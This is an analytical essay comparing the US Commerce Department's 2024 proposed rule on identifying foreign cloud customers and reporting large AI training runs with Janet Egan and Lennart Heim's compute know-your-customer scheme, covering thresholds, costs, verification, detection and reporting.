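# Janet Egan on the Commerce Department's cloud customer identification rule

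## The proposed rule and Egan's part in the debate

On January 29, 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them rents machines to train a very large AI model. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers US export controls, issued the proposal as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Janet Egan, then a graduate student at Harvard, had argued for something similar three months earlier with Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) wanted cloud companies to check the customers who buy the most computing power, much as banks check theirs. The two schemes overlap a good deal, but Commerce's grew out of concern about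 hackers who rent American servers, while Egan and Heim were responding to dangerous AI models and a gap in the controls on chip exports.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) providers rent out processing, storage or networks, keeping the hardware while customers choose the operating system and applications to run on it. Three American companies, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud, held about two-thirds of the roughly $180 billion world market, according to Allison and Triolo's *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024).

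AI developers rent large amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run models, because training requires so much of it. Compute can be measured as a total number of arithmetic operations. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, which far outpaced the fall in hardware prices. Most developers cannot afford to build and maintain data centers on that scale, so they rent from what Egan and Heim call a compute provider, meaning any entity that gives others access to computing power. This is usually a cloud company.

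US export controls did not cover this arrangement. In October 2022 the government barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, and it widened the ban a year later. Both sets of rules treated the chip as a good shipped to a buyer. A company with remote access, meaning that it uses the same chip over a network, imports nothing. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, traces the gap to several advisory opinions since 2009 in which the Bureau has not treated cloud services as an item it can control.

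It is hard to know how much Chinese developers have used the gap inside the United States. In one case, Reuters journalists found from Chinese procurement documents that Shenzhen University had used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon Web Services, as a CNAS fellow recounts in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It thinks that Chinese companies probably use data centers in the United States too, but that they prefer third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. If so, a duty on American providers would miss a good part of the problem, since much of the capacity is in foreign data centers that merely run on American chips.

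Egan and Heim thought that renting also gave the government an advantage. The government cannot recall a chip that has left the country or stop its owner from combining it with others. A cloud provider sells computing for a period, knows from its billing how much each customer uses, and can shut off access at any time. That control is of little use if the provider has never checked who the customer is, and in 2023 American cloud companies were not legally required to check before selling access to advanced AI compute.

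### The model from banking

In banking, know-your-customer (KYC) rules address the same difficulty. A bank must verify a client's identity before serving them, and keep checking afterwards, so that criminals cannot move money under false names. In the United States this duty comes mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress strengthened through the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. As Egan and Heim describe it, a bank runs a customer identification program, assesses the risk that each client poses and examines the riskier ones more closely. It also monitors accounts and reports suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network.

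When the client is a company, the bank may learn very little from the name on the account, so it must also identify the beneficial owners. These are the individuals who substantially control the company or own at least 25 percent of it. Commerce used the same two tests in its proposed cloud rule.

Egan and Heim acknowledge that the banking precedent is only partly encouraging. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, people began splitting larger sums across days and accounts, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim also cite an estimate that compliance cost American financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022. They expected their cloud scheme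 to cost far less, but only because it would apply to a handful of very large customers.

### From hackers to AI training runs

The rule originated in concerns about computer crime. On January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on "malicious cyber-enabled activities". The SolarWinds breach had been discovered in 2020. In that breach, hackers linked to Russia got into US and allied government networks, partly by hijacking Microsoft-managed cloud services.

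According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, hackers rent American servers, carry out a theft or an intrusion, and move to other rented servers before investigators catch up. Some rent through a foreign reseller, which holds an account with an American provider and resells the capacity. If the reseller keeps no record of its customers, investigators who subpoena the American provider learn only the reseller's name. Trump therefore ordered the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations that would make providers verify the identity of foreign account holders (section 1 of the order) and would let the Secretary restrict accounts that foreign hackers use (section 2). The Secretary could also exempt providers, such as those that follow good security practices.

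The Department of Commerce (2021) took its first step towards the rule on September 24, 2021, when it issued an advance notice, a request for views that an agency makes before drafting a rule. It opened docket DOC-2021-0007, the public file that the later proposal would share, and set October 25 as the deadline for comments. The department received 21. Commenters said that providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, though most providers asked for an email address and a means of payment. Commenters generally supported verification, but some thought that capable hackers would get around any identity check. Most worried about cost, and some warned that the threat of restrictions would push foreign customers towards providers headquartered abroad.

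The effort then stalled. Allison and Triolo put this down to resistance from industry early in the Biden administration. The White House did promise to carry out Trump's order in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of 2023, but AI gave the project its new momentum. On October 30, 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long order on AI safety and security, and section 4.2 added two things to the unfinished rule:

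- Under section 4.2(c), Commerce was to propose that providers report each foreign person who uses their services to train a large AI model, if the model might be capable of helping with "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Foreign resellers would have to pass the same information up to the American provider, which would forward it to the department.
- Under section 4.2(d), providers would have to make sure that their foreign resellers verify the identity of their own foreign customers.

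Biden gave the department until January 28, 2024, to propose the rule, and the proposal appeared in the Federal Register the next day. The public had until April 29 to comment.

Section 4.2(c) describes the world's largest AI models by their possible use in malicious cyber activity, although their makers and critics worry at least as much about biological weapons. The legal basis for the rule probably explains this. Both presidents relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law from the 1970s that also underpins US sanctions, and the emergency that Commerce invoked for its rule concerned foreign hacking. Allison and Triolo note that some scholars had already criticized the expansive use of the act under Trump, and warn that a court challenge could weaken the sanctions that depend on it.

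Allison and Triolo see three aims in the proposal: hindering hackers, making it harder for Chinese companies to get around the chip controls, and monitoring frontier AI more generally. Only the first is clear from the rule's title. In its comment on the proposal, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET 2024) asked the Bureau to explain more clearly why it wanted to monitor AI models with cyber uses, so that companies could match their checks to the threat and allied governments would have a reason to adopt similar rules. It also recommended starting with customer identification alone. The request for a clearer explanation seems fair, because a provider looking for hackers will worry about small, short-lived accounts with false names, whereas a provider looking for frontier training runs can ignore nearly all of its customers and study a few.

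### What Commerce proposed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal has four main parts. Two of them carry out Trump's order and two carry out Biden's.

The broadest part of the proposed rule would require every American IaaS provider to write and follow a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a procedure for collecting identifying details from all customers and verifying the identities of foreign customers, including beneficial owners. Providers could adapt the procedure to their business as long as it met minimum standards. They would have to certify each year that they had reviewed and updated it.

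The proposed rule would also require American providers to police their foreign resellers, which Commerce cannot easily supervise itself. A provider could do business only with foreign resellers that maintain an adequate customer identification program (CIP). If it had evidence that a reseller had failed to do so, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

The AI provisions would require providers to report any transaction they know of that could allow a foreign person to train a large model of the kind Biden's order describes. Commerce would define such models by technical conditions, including a compute threshold, and could revise those conditions as the technology changed. The order had provisionally set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

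Finally, the Secretary could impose the "special measures" in Trump's order. After an investigation, Commerce could ban or put conditions on accounts held by a foreign person with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, or all accounts from a foreign jurisdiction where such activity is common.

The department expected to give companies about a year to comply after a final rule. Allison and Triolo, writing on the day the comment period closed, thought that some version of the scheme was coming and that complaints from industry and allies were unlikely to stop it. Two years later, in spring 2026, cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers.

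### Egan's texts and their dates

Egan was a director in Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and worked on 5G security, foreign interference, foreign investment and critical infrastructure, according to *Janet Egan*, her biography at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. She also served on the prime minister's taskforce on critical technologies and was the first director of policy in Australia's Office of Supply Chain Resilience. When she wrote about KYC for the cloud in 2023, she was on unpaid leave from the Australian government, studying for a master's degree in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. She is now a senior fellow at CNAS and deputy director of its technology and national security program, according to Just Security's *Janet Egan*.

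Egan's paper with Heim dates from October 2023, shortly before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, so it is an independent proposal rather than a response to the government's plans. Egan and Heim credit Microsoft and other researchers with having suggested the idea. They knew of Trump's order and saw it as a possible legal basis. They suggested combining the order's scheme with their own in tiers, with light checks for all IaaS customers and thorough ones for those at the AI frontier. If Trump's order proved too narrow, they wrote, the president should consider issuing another. They expected to need that extra authority to cover hardware sellers and companies that train models on their own machines.

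Their next text was *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan 2023), a public comment dated December 15, 2023. They submitted it to a different docket, BIS-2022-0025, in which the Bureau was revising its controls on chip exports and had asked what to do about remote access. The comment predates the proposed rule by six weeks, but Heim and Egan knew from Biden's order what Commerce had to produce. It is the closest Egan came to judging the rule's design, and it is favorable on the whole. Heim and Egan wrote that the order's measures on foreign customers, together with its reporting duties for American AI developers, "form the basis of a KYC scheme". Their main reservation was about the cyber wording. They wanted Commerce to state explicitly that providers must also report models that pose other kinds of danger, so that a later change in the definition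 would not exclude such models.

In March 2024, while the proposed rule was open for public comment, Egan was the third of eight authors on a longer study, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which takes Biden's order as its case study. The study describes the CIP as "essentially" a KYC program and credits it to Biden's order, although the duty to identify direct customers goes back to Trump's. It argues that the government had begun to turn compute providers into record keepers and could also have them verify what customers do and cut off those who break the rules. It is uncertain how much of this is Egan's own opinion, because the paper lists her among its primary authors but also warns that authorship "does not imply agreement with every claim".

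Egan does not seem to have filed a comment on docket DOC-2021-0007 or published an article about the proposed rule. Tim Fist, her co-author on the March paper and then a fellow at CNAS, explained the rule to readers of the newsletter ChinaTalk two days after it came out (Welch 2024, *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*), but his reading cannot be taken as hers. Her view has to be inferred from her related writing, nearly all of it with Heim. Her main solo text on cloud access came later and addresses a different measure, the Biden administration's short-lived AI diffusion framework of January 2025. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) credits the framework with closing "a well-known loophole" because it required companies to keep Chinese actors from training frontier models through the cloud.

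## Deciding which providers, customers and computing to cover

The Commerce Department's proposed rule would cover every IaaS account and also require reports on very large AI training runs by foreign customers. Egan and Heim would focus on those training runs and exempt almost every other account.

### Every account or only the largest

The proposed rule's definition of IaaS covers free trials, virtual machines and whole physical servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted a wide definition because hackers use many kinds of service. It interpreted the definition to include content delivery networks (which keep copies of web content close to its readers), proxy services (which relay traffic through another machine) and domain name resolution (which turns a web address into a numerical one). American resellers would also count as providers, although they could adopt the CIP of the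 company they buy from. The Bureau considered exempting small companies but decided against it because attackers could then work through them.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of cloud providers, web hosts and domain registries, objected that some of these services do not fit the Bureau's definition. A customer of a content delivery network chooses which files to store but cannot install an operating system. If storing a user's files were enough, the coalition argued, the rule would also cover email, blogs and family photo albums. It had some reason to worry, because the Motion Picture Association had already urged a reading that covered domain registration, online advertising and payment processing. BSA (2024), the software industry's trade group, asked Commerce to explicitly exclude any service in which customers use the provider's own software or tools.

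None of this would arise under Egan and Heim's scheme, which applies KYC only to customers whose computing passes a high threshold. Their December 2023 comment excluded all cloud use that does not involve export-controlled AI chips, which they thought was probably most cloud use. They accepted that the threshold would miss some dangerous work, such as certain specialized models that need little compute but raise concerns about biochemical weapons. They argued that a threshold low enough to catch these models would burden the industry and give the government more information than it could use. They preferred to handle such models by other means, such as intelligence monitoring of suspicious actors. Below the threshold, they wanted mainly aggregate figures, with providers telling Commerce every six months how much AI computing they had contracted to each region.

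Egan and Heim's tiered scheme would combine the two designs. Commerce could use Trump's Executive Order 13984 to require light checks of all IaaS customers, and reserve full due diligence for those who cross the compute threshold. For these customers, a provider would establish who owns and manages the customer, ask what the computing is for, and watch for use that does not match the stated purpose. Egan and Heim did not detail the lighter checks.

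The proposed rule also has two layers, though they differ somewhat from these tiers. The identity details in a report on a training run are nearly the same as those the provider must collect from any foreign customer: name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. Providers are supposed to match their checks to the risk, so a sensible provider would look more closely at a customer who spends hundreds of millions of dollars. But the rule sets the same minimum for that customer as for someone who rents a proxy server.

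### The compute threshold

Egan and Heim chose to measure the total compute that goes into a model, rather than chip speed, because they cared about capability and models trained with more compute are typically more capable. Chip speed is measured in operations per second, while total compute is the number of operations, which depends on how many chips a developer uses and for how long. Cloud providers can easily work out this total. They bill by the chip-hour and know which chips they have rented out, so they can convert a bill into a number of operations without looking at the customer's code or data.

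A customer's bill gives only a rough idea of the size of any one model. Developers run experiments and repeat parts of the work, so Egan and Heim estimated that total use could be two to four times the compute of the training itself. A company could also use a very large amount of computing just by serving an existing model to millions of people. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, this could still trigger an identity check, because the provider counts the customer's accumulated computing. Commerce's reporting requirement depends on whether the customer is training a particular kind of model, which is harder for a provider to know.

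Egan and Heim raised the compute threshold they favored within two months. In October 2023 they suggested starting at the compute used for the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. By December they supported the threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's order, which they called "imperfect" but suitable as a first definition because it excluded all existing models and would cover the next generation. GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, was well below that threshold. The change loosened their proposal significantly, although it mattered less if larger models were about to arrive.

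Egan and Heim always meant the compute threshold to change. If developers find ways to get the same results from less compute, a fixed threshold will miss models it was meant to catch, and the government may need to lower it. If society becomes better at managing the risks, the government could raise it. They wanted regular reviews with industry to consider factors besides computing power.

The growth of training runs is another reason for review. Heim and Egan expected training compute to keep doubling every six to twelve months, which implies an 8- to 64-fold increase over the three years to December 2026. This is a projection, but growth on that scale would put a threshold set just above the models of 2023 well within reach of ordinary frontier developers. The scheme would then cover more customers each year unless the government raised the threshold. Gains in efficiency, however, would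 be a reason to lower it.

Inference, the computing done when a model is used, complicates the measure further. If a developer improves a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, the training total does not include that extra computing. Egan and Heim left inference out of their proposal and mentioned oversight of it as a possible later step. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), who wrote CSET's comment on the proposed rule, point out that developers have strong incentives to cut the compute needed for training and inference. They add that developers may be able to spread a training run over several data centers or providers. They still thought that a compute threshold was probably the best option. BSA agreed and asked Commerce to adopt 10^26, even though that threshold would miss powerful smaller models and could cover large users who were not training anything.

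Commerce had not adopted that number, or any other. The proposed rule leaves the technical conditions to later notices in the Federal Register, and says only that they "may include" a limit on compute. Tim Fist criticized this gap in Welch's ChinaTalk article. The only figure he could find was a requirement that a model have "at least tens of billions of parameters", the numbers a model learns in training, and he called this "weirdly poorly specified". He acknowledged that Commerce might want room to update the definition. But a provider has to decide whether to report a training run before anyone can test the finished model, so it needs a criterion it can measure in advance. Fist thought compute was the only real candidate, and wanted Commerce to say whether the order's thresholds applied and to commit to updating them.

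The delay also affected how much say the industry would have, because Commerce planned to issue the conditions as interpretive rules, which agencies can normally publish without first asking for comments. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that this would be unlawful for conditions with binding effect. It added that until the conditions appeared, a cautious provider would have to treat every foreign customer's work on any AI model as reportable. A threshold that Commerce can change quickly is close to what Egan and Heim wanted, but they also wanted industry to be involved in any changes.

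### Other dangers, American customers and deployment

Even with a settled compute threshold, the rule would cover only models that could help with malicious cyber activity. This limit had no effect under the order's first definition, which included every model above 10^26 operations. Once Commerce began to refine the definition, however, the rule could exclude a large model that was dangerous for biology but poor at hacking. As a precaution, Heim and Egan asked Commerce to name other dangerous models explicitly.

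The risk seems small for general-purpose models. Feldgoise and Dohmen judged that any model able to write computer code, which includes most recent language models, would meet the cyber test. They complained that the wording covered too much and asked for guidance to narrow it. Heim and Egan's amendment would therefore matter mainly for very large specialized models. The small specialized models that Egan and Heim had mentioned in October would stay below the threshold regardless of the definition.

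Both executive orders concern foreign persons, so the rule would not make providers verify American customers or report American training runs. Heim and colleagues proposed that providers also record and validate domestic customers who use compute at frontier levels, because dangerous models can come from American companies too. Biden's order did require American developers to report to the government themselves. If cloud providers also kept records, the government could check developers' reports against them.

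Heim and colleagues also wanted to cover technology companies that train models in their own data centers, so that a company could not avoid coverage by calling its computing internal. The industry comments suggest that it might be hard to get the extra authority for this from an executive order alone. Even before any extension to domestic customers, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected to the proposal because it doubted that the emergency powers act behind the rule lets Commerce regulate dealings entirely among Americans.

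Feldgoise and Dohmen questioned the focus on training. The harm from a model depends largely on how people use it, and a hacker does not need to train one. Criminals had recently used Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download. Feldgoise and Dohmen suggested that Commerce might do better to look for dangerous models running on cloud services, if that was technically feasible.

This is a good objection to the rule's stated purpose. It has less force against Egan and Heim, who wanted the government to learn about new capabilities early and to know which companies were developing them. Monitoring deployment would also give up the main advantage of a threshold, because a hacker who runs a downloaded model may use no more computing than an ordinary customer, and a provider could hardly tell them apart by usage.

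### What the checks would cost

The Bureau estimated that the rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the Bureau did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low estimate counts only 25 core providers, while the high estimate adds 1,812 telecommunications resellers. The Bureau said most of these resellers probably do not resell IaaS.

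The Bureau allowed 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39, to check each new account. In its low case, it assumed that 20 companies would each open 100 accounts a year that needed checking, or 2,000 in total. That seems far too few for the core of the American cloud industry, which includes Amazon Web Services and Microsoft.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition disputed both parts of the calculation. It found more than 17,000 firms in the census category that it thought best matched the Bureau's definition. It also cited a 2022 survey of global banks, in which a single KYC review cost between $500 and $4,500 and took at least 31 days. Even at the lowest of these prices, the 1.8 million checks in the Bureau's high estimate would alone cost about $920 million a year. The bank figures probably overstate the cost, since the rule would let providers design their own procedures and would not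 make them verify national identification numbers. But $39 looks low for checking a foreign company with several layers of owners.

The exemption for American customers would save less than it appears to. BSA pointed out that a provider must examine all its customers to learn which are foreign, which could mean searching for the owners of every corporate customer and reading documents in many languages. The Bureau could not quantify the benefits to compare with these costs. The coalition also cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which had concluded in September 2023 that verifying foreign customers was unlikely to reduce the abuse of American infrastructure.

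Heim and Egan had answered the cost objection four months before these comments. They cited an estimate that financial companies in the United States and Canada spent $56.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. Banks, they wrote, have to apply KYC to every customer and to every transaction above $10,000, whereas a cloud scheme with a threshold of 10^26 operations would affect only a few providers and developers, all of them able to afford it. A training run of that size would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a provider would usually investigate a customer spending that much anyway.

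This is convincing as a defense of their own scheme, and the Bureau's figures support it. Processing reports on AI training, together with the paperwork from foreign resellers, makes up only about 9 percent of the estimated cost at either end of the range. BSA also accepted that KYC could be useful for AI if Commerce aimed it at the most capable models.

The reply does not defend the proposed rule as a whole. Most of the cost comes from the customer identification programs, which have no compute threshold and apply even to free trials. In that respect the rule resembles the banking system that Heim and Egan presented as the expensive alternative. Their tiered scheme has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because its lower tier would also cover every IaaS customer and they never estimated the cost. The scheme would stay cheap only if the lower tier's checks were light, and the industry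 did not consider Commerce's checks light.

### Computing outside the United States

The rule would apply to American companies and their foreign branches, but not to their foreign subsidiaries. Commenters on the 2021 notice argued that including subsidiaries would go beyond Trump's order, and the Bureau agreed. The rule could therefore cover a data center in Singapore that an American company ran directly, but not one it ran through a locally incorporated firm.

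This weakens one of Egan and Heim's arguments for acting early. They thought even a purely domestic scheme would have global effects, because American technology companies owned most of the world's 335 to 1,325 data centers large enough for a major training run. But ownership by an American parent does not produce those effects if the computing is sold by a subsidiary the rule doesn't cover. Egan and Heim themselves warned that American providers might move their overseas data centers into foreign entities to escape regulation.

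Customers might leave too. BSA thought those who had to wait for verification before opening an account would be tempted by foreign providers with no such delay. The AI reports might also deter respectable companies in allied countries. Fist asked whether a French AI laboratory would want an American cloud company, often a direct competitor, to keep track of the models it was developing. Heim and Egan expected few customers to leave at first, because data protection laws and the need for fast connections tie many of them to nearby data centers. But they thought the United States could not shape the market alone in the longer term.

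Egan and Heim therefore wanted the State Department to seek matching rules abroad while Commerce built the domestic scheme. They listed Britain, the EU members, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Japan and South Korea among the countries to approach first. For the longer term, they proposed an intergovernmental body like the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to agree on standards against money laundering, and which publishes lists of countries that fall short. They thought the United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused to join, but expected goodwill to work better. They also advised American diplomats to stress how little the scheme would cost, particularly in Europe, where the EU's AI Act was about to impose its own burdens. That argument is much easier to make for a rule that covers a few AI developers than for one that covers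 every rented server.

For the AI provisions, Feldgoise and Dohmen advised Commerce to persuade allies to adopt similar systems before requiring any reports on training, because acting first could antagonize those governments and drive their developers to other providers. BSA suggested that developers report their compute to their own governments, which would then share the information. This might avoid the conflict. Heim and Egan were more willing to have Commerce begin alone. They wrote that if monitoring showed developers were moving to less regulated countries, this might justify "a more muscular export control approach".

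## Checking customers, detecting training runs and reporting them

Commerce's proposed rule would require cloud providers to identify foreign customers before opening their accounts, and later to detect whether those customers train very large models. Egan and Heim propose that providers first measure how much computing customers use, and check their identities only when that use nears the threshold.

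### Identifying the customer

The two schemes would collect different information about a corporate customer.

| | Proposed rule | Egan and Heim |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Business names, country of organization, principal place of business, places where it will use the service | Name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, articles of association, tax number or equivalent |
| People | Beneficial owners, with the same details as the customer | Directors, senior managers, board members and beneficial owners; for owners and key staff also aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number |
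| Payment and contact | Source of payment, email address, telephone number, IP addresses with times of access | No set list, but unclear funding or IP addresses in a country of concern count as warning signs |
| Purpose | Nothing when the account opens | A general description, which the provider compares with later use |

Commerce's list is suited to helping investigators trace hackers through a payment card or an IP address. Egan and Heim's list is more like the file a bank keeps on a corporate client, and would be more useful for finding out whether a little-known company is acting for a foreign military.

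The Bureau of Industry and Security left out national identification numbers because commenters on the 2021 notice had convinced it that checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome. A provider could verify a customer with documents, other means or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity. Leaving the numbers out makes sense for small accounts but less so for the largest customers, for whom the burden of a few extra checks would hardly matter.

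The largest customers also have the most resources to deceive cloud providers. Heim and colleagues warn that a customer can falsify much of the information providers usually collect. They suggest checking determined and well-funded customers with the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company and its owners.

Egan and Heim thought ownership details would be easy to get because companies already have to give them to their banks. They also expected help from a new federal requirement that companies registered in the United States report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, starting in January 2024. But in March 2025 the network exempted all companies formed in the United States, leaving the requirement only for foreign companies registered to do business in an American state.

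The exemption weakens Egan and Heim's argument where they most needed it. They worried about shell companies, and a foreign developer that sets one up in the United States no longer has to file its owners' names. The requirement never applied to foreign companies that rent American servers without registering in the country. In both cases the provider has to rely on the customer's own statements, the records the customer keeps for its bank, and any company registers that are open to inspection. Egan and Heim did expect some customers to hide their owners whatever the reporting rules, and suggested spot checks by government investigators, which would be manageable with so few customers above the threshold.

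### Converting a bill into operations

A provider estimates how much computing a customer has used by multiplying the number of chips, the time rented, each chip's peak speed and its utilization. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Heim and Egan work out what it would take to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, in 60 days on Nvidia's H100 chip at 40 percent utilization. Their answer is at least 48,000 chips and $350 million. The steps are as follows:

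- An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision they assume. At 40 percent utilization, that makes 4 × 10^14 per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour.
- Dividing 10^26 by 1.44 × 10^18 gives about 69 million chip-hours.
- There are 1,440 hours in 60 days, so the customer needs about 48,000 chips.
- At $5 per chip-hour, the bill comes to about $347 million.

Heim and colleagues later gave a different example for the same threshold, a cluster of around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. That number of chips seems too high. By the same arithmetic, the cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and 38,000 chips would be enough to reach the threshold.

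Egan and Heim wanted providers to set warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and to cut off any customer who reached the threshold without passing the identity check. If the customer in the example trains at a steady pace, the first warning comes on day 30, after it has spent about $174 million, and the second on day 48, after it has spent about $278 million.

These dates depend on the provider knowing the utilization, which does not appear on a bill. A provider that assumed peak speed would count 2.5 times as many operations. Its warnings would come on days 12 and 19, and by its count the customer would reach the threshold on day 24. Counting at peak speed is safer for the government, but it would also cover customers whose real computing is well below the threshold. Heim and colleagues would use an assumed average utilization for a first estimate. The provider could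 improve on that by reading the chips' performance counters or measuring the power the chips draw.

A warning would seldom be the first sign of a large training run. Heim and Egan wrote that a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, which often built large clusters to order. They expected nearly all customers to be either far below the threshold or clearly above it from the start, so the warnings are mainly for the few whose use grows during a contract. That was reasonable in 2023, but it depends on the hardware. If chips were four times as fast, 12,000 would do the same work, and as more customers order clusters of that size, each one will stand out less.

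### Telling training from other uses

A company billed for 69 million chip-hours could be training one enormous model, training many small ones or answering questions from millions of users. Heim and Egan thought providers could usually tell training from inference by the type of cluster and its network traffic.

Training a large model requires thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, because the chips must repeatedly combine their results. Inference can run on many small groups of chips in different data centers. A training cluster also exchanges relatively little data with the outside world, while a cluster that serves users constantly sends short messages to many different addresses. Demand from users tends to fall at night, whereas the chips in a training run work steadily and in step with each other, which shows up in their power use.

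Some experiments support this. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT, which distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. But researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the classifier. Heim and colleagues also say that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government. They interviewed six commercial providers and found that many already collect this kind of data to improve their services. They would have providers ask customers what they are doing, compare the answer with the technical signs and follow up when the two don't match.

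None of these signs shows what data a model is learning from, what it will be able to do or whether its developer has tested it for dangerous abilities. A provider would have to read the customer's code and data to learn that. Egan and Heim ruled this out, writing that their scheme would need no "system-level insights". But the appendix to Heim and Egan's comment lists diagnostic tools that reveal how a chip uses its memory and which small programs it is running. These tools are more intrusive than billing records, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some such data could expose details of a customer's work. The promise of privacy is therefore more convincing for measuring how much computing a customer uses than for establishing what the computing is for.

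### Splitting the work between providers

As with structuring in banking, a developer could avoid detection by splitting its purchases. If it bought 40 percent of the threshold amount from each of three cloud providers, it would have 120 percent in total without triggering even the 50 percent warning at any of them.

Heim and Egan proposed that providers share information about customers who are approaching the threshold. They suggested using private set intersection to limit what competitors learn about each other. This cryptographic method lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. A provider would learn that one of its large customers was also a large customer elsewhere, but nothing else about its competitor's business.

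The method would catch the developer in the example only if the providers' lists included customers well below the first warning level. With three providers, the lists would have to start at a third of the threshold or lower, and with five, at a fifth or lower. The customer would also have to appear under the same identity on each list. A developer that used a different shell company with each provider would not produce a match unless the providers had identified the owner behind those companies, so the method relies on the ownership checks described above.

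Splitting a training run across three distant clusters at once would also be difficult, because the chips need fast connections. The developer could instead train for a while with one provider, save the unfinished model and continue with the next. To counter this, Heim and colleagues would have providers monitor the rate of computing as well as the total. In the worked example, reaching 40 percent of the threshold takes all 48,000 chips 24 days, and a provider would notice a cluster of that size whatever the final total. With a tenth of the chips, the developer would attract less attention, but the training would take 600 days.

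Antitrust law may also restrict competitors from exchanging information about their customers. Egan and Heim were somewhat encouraged by a joint statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They wanted the two agencies and Commerce to publish similar guidance for cloud providers, and thought Congress might have to protect the exchanges explicitly. Providers could instead each report to Commerce, which would add up the figures. But Commerce would then receive the names of customers who had not crossed any threshold, which is harder to justify on privacy grounds.

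The proposed rule has no way to add up a customer's use across providers. Its definition of a transaction includes arrangements designed to evade the special measures against hackers, but does not mention those designed to evade the AI reports. Each of the three providers would probably have nothing to report unless it had other evidence of the developer's plans.

### Reporting a training run

A provider must report when it has "knowledge" of a transaction that results or could result in a foreign person training a model covered by the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines knowledge much as it does in its export controls, so a provider has knowledge if it is aware that such a transaction is highly probable. Officials can infer this awareness if the provider consciously disregards facts or avoids learning them.

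This prevents a provider from ignoring evidence of a training run, but it does not specify what the provider must monitor. The rule would require each provider to describe the tools it uses to detect training runs, without prescribing any. Commerce asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a customer is training a covered model. Egan and Heim's usage warnings could serve as such signs.

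The provider would have to report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. If the contract makes the purpose clear, Commerce could hear about a run before it starts. In the 60-day example, a provider that recognized the run only at the 80 percent warning on day 48 would have until day 63 to report it, three days after the training ended. Foreign resellers would have 15 days to inform the American provider, which would have to file with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

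Besides the customer's identity, the report would contain:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and end dates
- information on training practices, including the main type of AI chip
- the policies for protecting the trained model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy it
- any security incident in the past four years that gave outsiders access to weights or source code.

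The provider can get the dates and the chip type from its own records and use them to estimate the number of operations. It would usually have to ask the customer about security, and Commerce could then ask for more information.

Besides passing on foreign resellers' reports, the provider would file a yearly certification of each reseller's customer identification program and hand over the program within ten days of a request. If a reseller failed to report training runs, the provider would first demand proof that the reseller had corrected the problem, and would have to suspend service if it had not. Egan and Heim say much less about resale. They would only have providers look into companies that sublet computing "where relevant", which would be a serious weakness if Chinese developers worked through intermediaries.

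In other respects, the rule would generate more reports than Egan and Heim first proposed. In October 2023 they suggested that providers keep records on all customers above the threshold but report only those who fit a high-risk profile, such as companies on a sanctions list or with strong ties to a country of concern, or customers who want far more computing than current leading models need. Under the rule, Commerce would receive a report on every covered foreign run, including one by a French or Japanese company with nothing suspicious about it.

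### What providers could do beyond keeping records

Heim and colleagues describe four roles that compute providers could play in regulating AI. Securers protect models from theft, record keepers store information about customers and usage, verifiers check what customers report, and enforcers deny computing to those who break the rules. The proposed rule would mainly make providers record keepers.

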